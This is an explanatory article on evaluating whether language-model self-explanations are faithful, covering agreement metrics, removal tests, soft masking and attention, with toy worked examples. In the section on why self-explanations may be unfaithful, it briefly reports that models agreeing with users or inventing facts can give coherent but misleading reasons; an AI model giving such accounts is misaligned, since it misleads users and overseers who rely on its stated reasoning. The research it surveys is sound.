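# Evaluating the faithfulness of language-model explanations against attention, feature attribution and human rationales

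## What a model's rationale is and what it means for one to be faithful

A language model is a program that continues text. It can label a movie review as positive or negative and, if asked, give a reason for the label. A *rationale* is anything presented as the reason for a model's answer, and a *self-explanation* is a rationale that the model itself writes when asked. Doctors, fact-checkers and ordinary users may rely on rationales when deciding whether to accept an answer, but this is sensible only if the rationale is connected to how the model produced the answer.

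No record of a model's true reason exists, so researchers cannot check its stated reason directly. They compare the stated reason with a *reference standard*, a substitute for the true reason that they can compute or collect. The usual references are the model's attention weights (the proportions in which its network mixes information from different input words), feature-attribution scores (estimates of how much each input word contributed to the output), and the words that people marked as evidence for the label.

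A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it, and repeats the step. A label such as "positive" is also a token, and its probability measures how likely the model is to produce that label after the preceding text. Researchers who can see this probability can change the input and measure how the probability changes. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they had to use a confidence figure that the model wrote as text.

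### Kinds of rationale

An *extractive rationale* consists only of words from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of textual explanations, that some researchers prefer the name "highlight" because "rationale" suggests human-like intent. One of their examples comes from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first sentence a white race dog is running on a track, in the second it is running around his yard, and the label is contradiction. An extractive rationale would contain only words from those two sentences. The *free-text explanation*, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard," supplies general knowledge that neither sentence contains, which is why free text suits reasoning tasks. Free text is also harder to test, because an experimenter can't measure its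 effect by deleting it from the input.

Free text can come after the answer or before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas, with x for the input, y for the answer, z for the explanation, and "~" for "drawn from the probabilities":

- answer first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- explanation first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

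In the first order, the model writes its explanation after the label, so the explanation cannot have caused the label, and the model can fit it to whatever label is there. Step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*, follows the second order. The reasoning comes before the answer and can affect it, but doesn't have to. The model still has access to the input x as well as the reasoning z, and may compute the answer from x much as it would have without z.

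Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge 100 movie reviews and score the importance of each word. Accuracy was 92% when the prompt asked for no explanation, 88% when the explanation came after the label and 85% when it came before. These gaps amount to a few reviews, too few to show which of the two orders is better. Huang and colleagues caution that a model's output depends on the prompt as well as on its weights (the numbers set in training), so the same weights under a different prompt are in effect a different model. A self-explanation therefore accounts, at best, for the answer the model gave under the prompt that requested the explanation.

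### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of this literature uses the definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction. Much later work measures plausibility by how closely a rationale matches the reasons people give. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, developers might train a separate component on human-written explanations and use it to justify each of a model's decisions. Its justifications will probably sound right because it was trained to write like a person, but nothing makes them reflect how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation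 of this sort, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that setting, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their examples, an imaginary system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because good-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

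The reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, is easier to overlook. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how it could arise in tools that put a model's internal states into words. One component writes a description of an internal state, and a second tries to recover the state from that description. The descriptions could become a code that no person can read, even though the second component recovers the state from it perfectly.

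An invented example shows how the two properties come apart in a single rationale. The review is "The plot drags but the acting is superb". The toy model's score for "positive", in percentage points, starts at 50. It gains 30 if "superb" is present, loses 20 if "drags" is present, and gains 20 if "drags" and "but" are both present. For the full sentence that makes

50 + 30 − 20 + 20 = 80,

and the model answers "positive". Asked which words it relied on, it names "acting" and "superb". Annotators asked to mark the evidence for a positive label chose the same two words. The toy model also has attention weights, which sum to one.

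| Word | Attention weight | Model's rationale | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | .05 | | |
| plot | .08 | | |
| drags | .25 | | |
| but | .12 | | |
| the | .05 | | |
| acting | .10 | yes | yes |
| is | .05 | | |
| superb | .30 | yes | yes |

The rationale agrees perfectly with the annotators, but only half of it matches the formula. "Superb" adds 30 points, while "acting" does not appear in the formula, so removing it from the review would not change the score. The rationale also leaves out "drags" and "but", whose effects cancel in this sentence. A reader who wants to know what the model computed needs both words, though they aren't necessary for explaining why the score rose from 50 to 80.

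Even here, where the whole formula is visible, it is hard to classify an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against this yes-or-no classification in general. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and for some inputs the loss will be noticeable. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

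### Why every reference is a substitute

The toy rationale was easy to grade because the formula is a starting value plus three terms, each about particular words. A real model's computation can also be inspected when its developer publishes the weights, but it is arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, with no labels showing which part amounts to relying on "superb". Human judges cannot determine whether a rationale is faithful either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who could would already understand the model.

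*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that a model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. The model produces the explanation through the same process as the answer, with no separate access to how that process ran. Asking for an explanation may change the decision. Models also have habits, such as agreeing with the user or inventing facts, that produce coherent but misleading reasons. This is a position paper, and it argues that self-explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful without showing that they are generally unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an experiment from the same year, found that self-explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behavior, which suggests that they carry some information about it.

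In recent work on chain of thought, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that no gold metric for faithfulness exists where the model's underlying reasoning is unknown, and that existing metrics serve only as proxies. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), a chapter of Sun's thesis, makes the same point. It therefore measures how far the proxies agree with one another and does not claim to verify any of them. Sun reports that improving a model on one metric did not consistently improve it on others, so the proxies are not interchangeable.

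*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) had no examples of faithful explanations to train on, so it used a substitute. The researchers identified an influential word in each input, such as "hate" in a sentence about hating to wake up early, and treated an explanation naming that word as a "pseudo-ground truth". They aimed only for explanations more faithful than the model's original ones.

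Each reference for judging a rationale measures something different. Human rationales show which words people take as evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, that agreement with people does not establish that the model relied on those words. Attention weights and attribution scores come from the model, but each reduces the model's computation to one number per word in a particular way. Removal tests, which delete the rationale's words (comprehensiveness) or keep only those words (sufficiency), measure how the model behaves on altered text.

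Behind all such checks Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
2. On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others to the reasoning, and their contributions are independent of one another.

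The toy model breaks the third, because "but" is worth 20 points when "drags" is present and nothing otherwise. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that all three fail for today's models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Always choosing the most likely token, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces the variation between runs but doesn't address the other two problems.

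### Measuring agreement

Once a study has a rationale and a reference, it needs a number for how well they match. For two sets of words the basic quantities are precision, the share of the rationale's words that are also in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that are also in the rationale. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the toy example, the two words with the most attention are {superb, drags}, and the model's rationale is {acting, superb}. If the attention words are the reference, the rationale matches one of the two, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5.

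Chance alone can produce part of that agreement. An eight-word sentence contains 28 pairs of words. One of them matches the reference completely, 12 share one word with it and 15 share none, so a pair drawn at random has an average F1 of 0.25, and 13 of the 28 pairs score 0.5 or better. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured this baseline on real data by drawing as many random words as the annotators had marked. On a scale to 100, random words scored 26.5 on e-SNLI, 33.9 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and 22.0 on a set of medical biographies. The language model Llama-3-8B, asked to name the same number of words, scored 28.8 on FEVER, which is worse than chance, though without the baseline a reader might take it for modest agreement with people.

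*Cohen's kappa* builds the correction in. It treats every word in the text as a decision to mark or not to mark, and compares the observed agreement A_o with the agreement A_e that would arise by chance, given how often each side marks words:

kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the toy case, the two sets agree on six of the eight words, since both contain "superb" and neither contains five of the others, so A_o is 0.75. Each set contains a quarter of the words, so A_e is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.33.

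Uncorrected agreement can be misleadingly high when marked words are rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a text of over 19,000 tokens, about 200 of which belong to the phenomenon being annotated. Two annotators who each marked 200 tokens, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text. Their F1 would be zero, since F1 ignores the words that neither annotator marked, and their kappa would be just below zero. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement statistics, treats F1's exclusion of those words as a basic difference from the other measures.

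Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, chose kappa over F1 because F1 does not correct for chance agreement and rises as the share of selected words approaches one half. Di Eugenio and Glass warn in *The Kappa Statistic* that kappa also depends on prevalence, meaning how common each label is. If the same two-word sets, still sharing one word, came from a text of 1,000 words, kappa would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, although the two sides would disagree on the same number of words as before. Kappas from short reviews and long articles are therefore not directly comparable.

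The F1 expected by chance rises with the number of selected words, usually written k. If both sides select k of the toy sentence's eight words at random, their average F1 is k/8.

| Sets compared in the eight-word sentence | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rationale and annotators' words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's rationale and the two most-attended words | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two random two-word sets, on average | 0.25 | 0.00 |
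| Two random four-word sets, on average | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At k = 6 the sets must share at least four words, so F1 never falls below 0.67. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that agreement generally rose as k approached the sentence length on e-SNLI, where annotators marked about four words per example. Which method looked best also depended on k. With a fixed k, attribution methods that alter the input and observe the output were among those that agreed best with people. They lost this advantage when Kamp and colleagues let k vary by method and sentence, counting only the words that scored above both neighbors and above the sentence's average.

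Self-explanations have the same weakness. When Fayyaz and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo choose how many words to name on FEVER, its F1 against the annotators was 29.5, compared with 43.2 when the prompt stated how many words the annotators had marked. Part of the apparent disagreement about which words matter was therefore about how many to list.

Attention and attribution give every word a score, and reducing the scores to a top-k set discards most of them. *Cosine similarity* compares the full lists. It multiplies the two scores for each word, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. If the toy rationale is written as 1 for "acting" and "superb" and 0 elsewhere, the products add up to .10 + .30 = .40, the lengths are about 0.437 and 1.414, and the cosine is 0.65. Here too, zero is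 a misleading baseline, because attention spread evenly over all eight words, which singles out none of them, would score 0.50 against the same rationale.

*Spearman rank correlation* compares the order of the scores, not their sizes, and ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The five most-attended words of the toy review are, in order, "superb", "drags", "but", "acting" and "plot". Suppose another method ranks them "superb", "acting", "drags", "but", "plot". "Acting" moves two places and "drags" and "but" move one each, so D is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

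Self-explanations produce many tied scores. The reviews that Huang and colleagues used averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT's importance scores took an average of only 2.72 distinct values per review when it explained first and 5.69 when it answered first. Most words therefore share their rank with several others, so a rank correlation has few differences in rank to compare.

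## Testing a rationale by removing or keeping the words it names

When a rationale and a reference disagree, an agreement score can't show which is right. For the toy review, the model's rationale is {acting, superb}, while the two words with the most attention are {superb, drags}. Most studies judge between such lists by altering the input and running the model again. If the model relied on certain words, its answer should weaken without them and stay roughly the same with only those words.

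### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives its chosen label on the full input x, x∖r for the input without the rationale's words, and r for those words alone. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

The label stays the same throughout, even if the model would choose a different one for the altered text. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score measures how far the words fall short of being enough. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explain its answer.

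In the toy example, removing "acting" and "superb" leaves 50 − 20 + 20 = 50, a loss of 30 points. Keeping only those two words gives 50 + 30 = 80, which is no loss. The table gives the same calculation for three other rationales, in percentage points.

| Rationale | Score without its words | Comprehensiveness | Score with only its words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
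| superb, but | 30 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| superb, drags | 50 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| superb, drags, but | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |

The model's own rationale does better than the most-attended words. The two lists tie on comprehensiveness, but the most-attended words, "superb" and "drags", give only 60 on their own because "but" is not there to cancel "drags". The set {superb, but} scores best. The full set of words in the formula, {superb, drags, but}, scores no better than {acting, superb}, because comprehensiveness measures net change and a rationale therefore loses credit for naming a word that counted against the answer.

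*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. The toy rationale is both, since it omits "drags" and "but" and cites "acting". Its sufficiency is still perfect, and deleting "acting" would change neither score. Removal tests can therefore miss cited words that had no influence, which matters when there is no limit on how many words a model can list.

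Attention and attribution methods score every word, so researchers have to decide how many of the top-scoring words to count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words that annotators marked in each dataset. They also computed faithfulness scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged them, and did the same for random orderings as a baseline.

Comparing scores with a random baseline changes how the results look. DeYoung and colleagues tested classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. On movie reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random orderings. On FEVER the figures were 0.037 and 0.034, so highly attended words mattered hardly more than random ones. LIME, an attribution method, scored 0.187 and 0.212 on the two datasets, but it had an advantage because it estimates importance by running the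 model on many altered copies of the input, which is close to what the test does.

Researchers still use both scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) adopted them because an earlier comparison with four other measures had found that they favor more faithful explanations and take little compute. Even so, the study computed them on only 200 inputs per dataset.

### Counting changed labels

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when an experimenter masks the rationale's words. It can be calculated from the predicted labels alone, without probabilities. In the toy case, removing {superb, but} lowers the score to 30 and flips the label, while removing {acting, superb} leaves it at exactly 50, on the boundary. Because the measure records only label changes, a fall from 51 to 49 counts but a much larger fall from 99 to 51 does not. Sun applies the same yes-or-no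 scoring to both ERASER measures. A rationale earns a point for comprehensiveness if removing its words changes the label, and a point for sufficiency if its words alone preserve the label, so higher is better for both.

Even a good rationale can have a low flip rate. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, the researchers asked Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, for the one most important word in a short text. For the smaller of two Tulu-2 models, masking that word flipped the sentiment label in 12.4% of 1,000 cases. The researchers also masked each word in turn and found that masking the one that lowered the label's probability most flipped the label in only 34.2% of cases. With two possible labels, hardly any one-word rationale could do better, so 12.4% is poor but should be compared with a maximum of about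 34%, not 100%.

Longer rationales can reach higher flip rates. Before any special training, the same model had a flip rate of 21.6% when it could list any number of words and 12.0% when it could list only one. The researchers therefore compared one-word rationales only with one another. Sun makes a similar adjustment when comparing single-token explanations with longer spans, choosing the number of top-ranked items so that every method removes the same number of tokens.

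### The first tests on self-explanations

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduced a test that needs only a model's written answers. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues had found that ChatGPT tended not to label a review once important words were missing, which made their removal scores hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues used this behavior as the signal. Their prompt said that some words might be redacted and offered "unknown" as a possible answer.

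The experimenters asked the model to list the words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine. A program then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]", and the model classified the redacted text in a new chat session. The rationale passed if the model could no longer give a label. A new session was needed because the earlier conversation would have revealed which result the experimenters wanted.

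In one variant, the model itself redacted the text. In another, it wrote a *counterfactual*, a minimally edited text that should get the opposite answer. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a résumé for a senior software job. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. It accepted the edited résumé in a new session, so the explanation passed the test.

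Madsen and colleagues tested five open models on four tasks and found that no type of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. For movie reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and self-redaction for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on only two of the four tasks. One of those two was a set of synthetic questions in which only a person and a place matter to a human reader. Rewording the prompts made little difference for that model. These models are several generations old, so the lasting result is that faithfulness on one task is weak evidence of faithfulness on another.

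A model could pass this test by redacting everything, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. They also discarded every input the model had misclassified, because a wrong first answer could make an unchanged "counterfactual" look successful. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against making evaluation depend on correct labels, since an explanation method should also work for errors, which are often what a developer wants explained. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pass without any access to its own workings. If it imitates people well enough both when labeling and when naming the important words, its labels and explanations will be consistent with each other.

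### What removal tests assume

One of the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified is *linearity*, which holds that parts of the input contribute independently to the model's output. This assumption allows an experimenter to delete a few words and attribute the resulting change to them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from it only that word-importance maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances".

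In the toy model, which isn't linear, removing "but" alone lowers the score by 20 points, while removing both "but" and "drags" doesn't lower it at all. Redundancy causes a different error. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either is enough to produce the label, removing one changes nothing, even if the model used both.

The *prediction assumption*, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, lets an experimenter use a shortened review as evidence about the original. The *model assumption*, that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, supports the further inference from a model's behavior to its reasoning process. Many studies don't attempt that inference. *ICE* (2026), which compares explanations with randomly chosen words, claims to measure only whether changing the highlighted words is associated with changes in the prediction, and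 makes no claim about the computation in between.

Some of the objections that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise to the three assumptions are more serious for removal tests than others. A single flipped label may be due to random variation between runs, but an experimenter can repeat the run or compare probabilities instead of single answers.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with, because a prediction that flips when "superb" is removed might be reacting to the disturbed sentence and not to the loss of that word. Removing an equal number of random words estimates the effect of disturbance alone. *ICE* draws 50 random sets for each measurement, which multiplies the computation by 50. The comparison isn't perfect, since deleting an adjective and deleting a comma may disturb a sentence to different degrees, but a rationale that does no better than random words provides no evidence that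 it is faithful.

A model's stored knowledge can also complicate these tests. A model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, and some models keep their label even when the whole input is masked. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that such behavior can count as evidence against the explanation, because the model evidently didn't need the words the explanation named. But this doesn't establish whether the model used those words when it had the full text. It may have used "superb" when the word was present and relied on what it learned in training only when the word was missing.

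### Unnatural inputs and soft masking

Deleting words can leave unnatural text, such as "The plot drags but the is". If a model becomes less confident on such text, it may have lost its evidence, or it may be handling text unlike its training data. *ICE* found that results could differ by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the experimenters removed the words. Under plain deletion, 18 of its 56 English set-ups were "anti-faithful" when compared with random words. Filling the gaps with retrieved words makes the text more natural, but the new words may carry some of the same signal as the old ones, in which case the test understates how much the originals mattered.

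*Soft masking* is another attempt at a remedy. Instead of editing the text, it changes each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes the test as blanking out a random fraction of each embedding. For a word with an importance score of 0.8, the test keeps on average 80% of the numbers when measuring sufficiency and 20% when measuring comprehensiveness. Because it uses all the scores, nobody has to choose a cutoff.

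Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the way researchers compare methods with this test. Their version measures the distance D between the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking, and divides by the distance D₀ that results from blanking every embedding:

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

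soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D₀

Higher results are better on both tests, but importance scores also determine how much text is masked. The sufficiency test keeps 40% of the words if a method's scores average 0.4, but only 10% if they average 0.1. A method can therefore do well just by giving every word a high score.

On movie reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17. Value Zeroing, which blanks out each word's internal representation to measure its effect, kept 8. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, higher than every real method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138. Attention scored 0.052. The test therefore mostly measures how much text is kept.

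Huang and Chan fix this by making every method keep the same share of words, π. They raise each score s to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average of s^α equals π. This keeps the words' ranking the same. Suppose two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, an average of 0.45. With α = 1/2, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, and the average becomes 0.6. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random maskings each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

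The table shows averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested. Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT are older methods that also use gradients.

| Method | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
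| Saliency | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

When the amount of text is held equal, every method beats random scores on sufficiency, and raw attention does best. On comprehensiveness, three of the gradient methods do worse than random scores. Grad-ELLM leads attention by only 0.004, which is too small to mean much, especially since Huang and Chan chose the number of model layers it combines based on what performed best for each dataset and model.

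Attention did less well on the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It beat random scores on sufficiency but averaged about the same as random on comprehensiveness (0.77 against 0.78 on one model, 0.51 against 0.50 on the other). It beat random on seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset but lost heavily on one dataset for each model. When Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their original values during masking, several methods consistently did better than attention, so some heavily attended words evidently had little effect on the output.

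The corrected test still has trouble with short rationales. The methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, but a typical rationale names only a handful of words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs more context than a few words provide or whether the methods rank the top words incorrectly. They also acknowledge that partly blanked embeddings may be unlike anything natural text produces, so soft masking may replace one kind of unnatural input with another.

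### Necessary words and sufficient words

Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording label flips. On Mistral, raw attention had the best average of all the methods in this test, although soft comprehensiveness had placed it level with random scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two tests can disagree without either being faulty, because they check different claims.

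They start with a proof that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two rationales in opposite orders. Imagine an input with four features and a model whose score is 20 when all four are present. With only some of them present, the scores are:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

The score with all four features is 20. For the rationale {2, 3}, keeping only those features gives 7, so sufficiency is 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4, which give 5, so comprehensiveness is 15. For {3, 4}, sufficiency is 14 and comprehensiveness is 19. {2, 3} is therefore better on sufficiency, where lower is better, while {3, 4} is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this example, so the reversal doesn't depend on words like "drags" that lower the answer's score.

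Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the ambiguity of rationales. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. But a bare list of words could mean that the model needed those words, or that those words were enough. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so a list can do well on one and badly on the other.

They describe every such test as a combination of three choices:

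- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs to set beside the original.
- *Assessment*: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favor.
- *Aggregation*: how to combine the results of several comparisons.

Comprehensiveness compares the model's score on the full input with its score when the rationale is removed, and a large drop counts in the rationale's favor. Sufficiency compares the full input with the rationale alone, and a small drop counts in its favor. Each measure makes only one comparison, so there are no results to combine. Averaging comprehensiveness over rationales made of the top 1% to 50% of tokens adds comparisons but assesses each drop in the same way. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features and correlates the drops in score with the groups' total attribution. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in terms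 of comparisons and how they are assessed and combined, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

The proof is sound and needs only one example, but it doesn't show how often the criteria conflict on real models. The broader argument, that the criteria share one standard of accuracy and differ only in the claim they test, is weaker. The scheme includes only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs, so a shared standard is partly built in. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would not accept that standard. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation they studied.

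Some disagreements look more like measurement error than the result of an unstated claim. A person who says that the model relied on "superb" isn't claiming anything about whether an experimenter should delete the word, mask it or replace it, yet *ICE* found gaps of up to 44 points between such methods. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the unstated claim or a source of measurement error.

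They test their approach on credit decisions. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these with Shapley values, which divide joint effects among the factors involved. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method gives 2 points to each of the joint factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the figure for credit use, even if it were a clerical error.

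Judging each factor by changing it alone would solve this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Spelling out such choices makes them easier to debate but doesn't always settle them. Shanklin and colleagues find that the law and its purposes support comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but don't determine how to treat joint effects.

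When experimenters ask a model to explain itself, they can specify in the prompt whether they want necessary or sufficient words, an option that lenders' statistical methods lack. Madsen and colleagues asked for words without which the sentiment could not be determined. Those are necessary words, so removal is the right test, and a poor sufficiency score would not count against the explanation. The prompt in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* asked for the most important word, which could mean either. A model might answer with a word that is enough to produce the label but isn't necessary for it, and the flip rate would then count a reasonable answer as unfaithful.

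## Attention distributions as the reference

Attention weights come from the same run that produced the answer, so, unlike removal tests, they don't require altering the text. They also take little computation to record. Because they are positive and sum to one, they look like a measure of how much each word counted, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether to read them that way.

### How attention works

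Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and updates all the vectors in every layer. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. To update token i, a layer goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training. The results are the token's *query* q, *key* k and *value* v.
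2. It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
3. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights that sum to one: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_w exp(s_iw), where w runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to update token i's vector.

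Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. In the toy review, "superb" has a weight of .30 and "acting" has .10, so the score of "superb" must be about 1.1 higher, because exp(1.1) is about 3.

Each layer runs these steps several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called a *head*, uses different matrices. In *decoder-only* models such as GPT and Llama, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. These models compute the next token from the vector at the last position, so researchers studying why a model answered "positive" usually take the attention weights from that position.

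Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what that information is. Suppose the toy model has one head, and each value is a single number that measures the push toward "positive".

| Word | Attention weight | Value | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | .30 | 100 | 30 |
| drags | .25 | −80 | −20 |
| but | .12 | 167 | 20 |
| acting | .10 | 0 | 0 |

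The other words have values of zero, and the starting score of 50 brings the total to 80. "Drags" has nearly as much weight as "superb" but counts against the answer. "Acting" has almost as much weight as "but" and contributes nothing. The value of "but" is high only because an earlier layer mixed information about "drags" into its vector, and the weights in the table don't show this.

### From many weights to one score per word

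Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each input token has 1,024 attention weights for a single answer token. The 405B version has 16,128. A study that compares attention with a rationale needs one score per word, and there are several ways to compute it from these weights.

The simplest option is to use only the last layer, as Huang and Chan did for the "raw attention" in their tests. By then, each position's vector contains information from many other positions, so a high weight on "but" may reflect information from "drags". Averaging over all layers and heads avoids choosing a layer, but it counts every head equally. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reviews earlier work that found heads in BERT that attend to a fixed relative position or follow one grammatical relation. A head that always puts its weight on the preceding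 token gives no information about which evidence mattered.

*Rollout* follows information through the layers. If "but" gives "drags" a weight of .6 in the first layer, and the answer position gives "but" a weight of .5 in the second, then the path from "drags" through "but" to the answer has a weight of .6 × .5 = .3. Rollout adds up these products over all paths, including those where a token keeps its own vector. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Abnar and Zuidema treated attention as a flow through the layers and found that the resulting scores agreed better with gradients and with the effects of deletion than raw attention did.

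Barbero and colleagues prove that, if the attention weights stay fixed, the influence of one token on another's final vector is at most a constant times the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the attention weights along each path. A token with little weight on every path therefore can't have much influence through the values, but a large weight doesn't guarantee any influence. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in a deep model.

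Another option is to multiply each attention weight by the size of the value it applies to. In the toy model, this gives "superb" 30, "drags" 20, "but" 20 and "acting" 0, so only the words in the formula get nonzero scores. The scores still don't show the direction of each word's effect, since a size is never negative.

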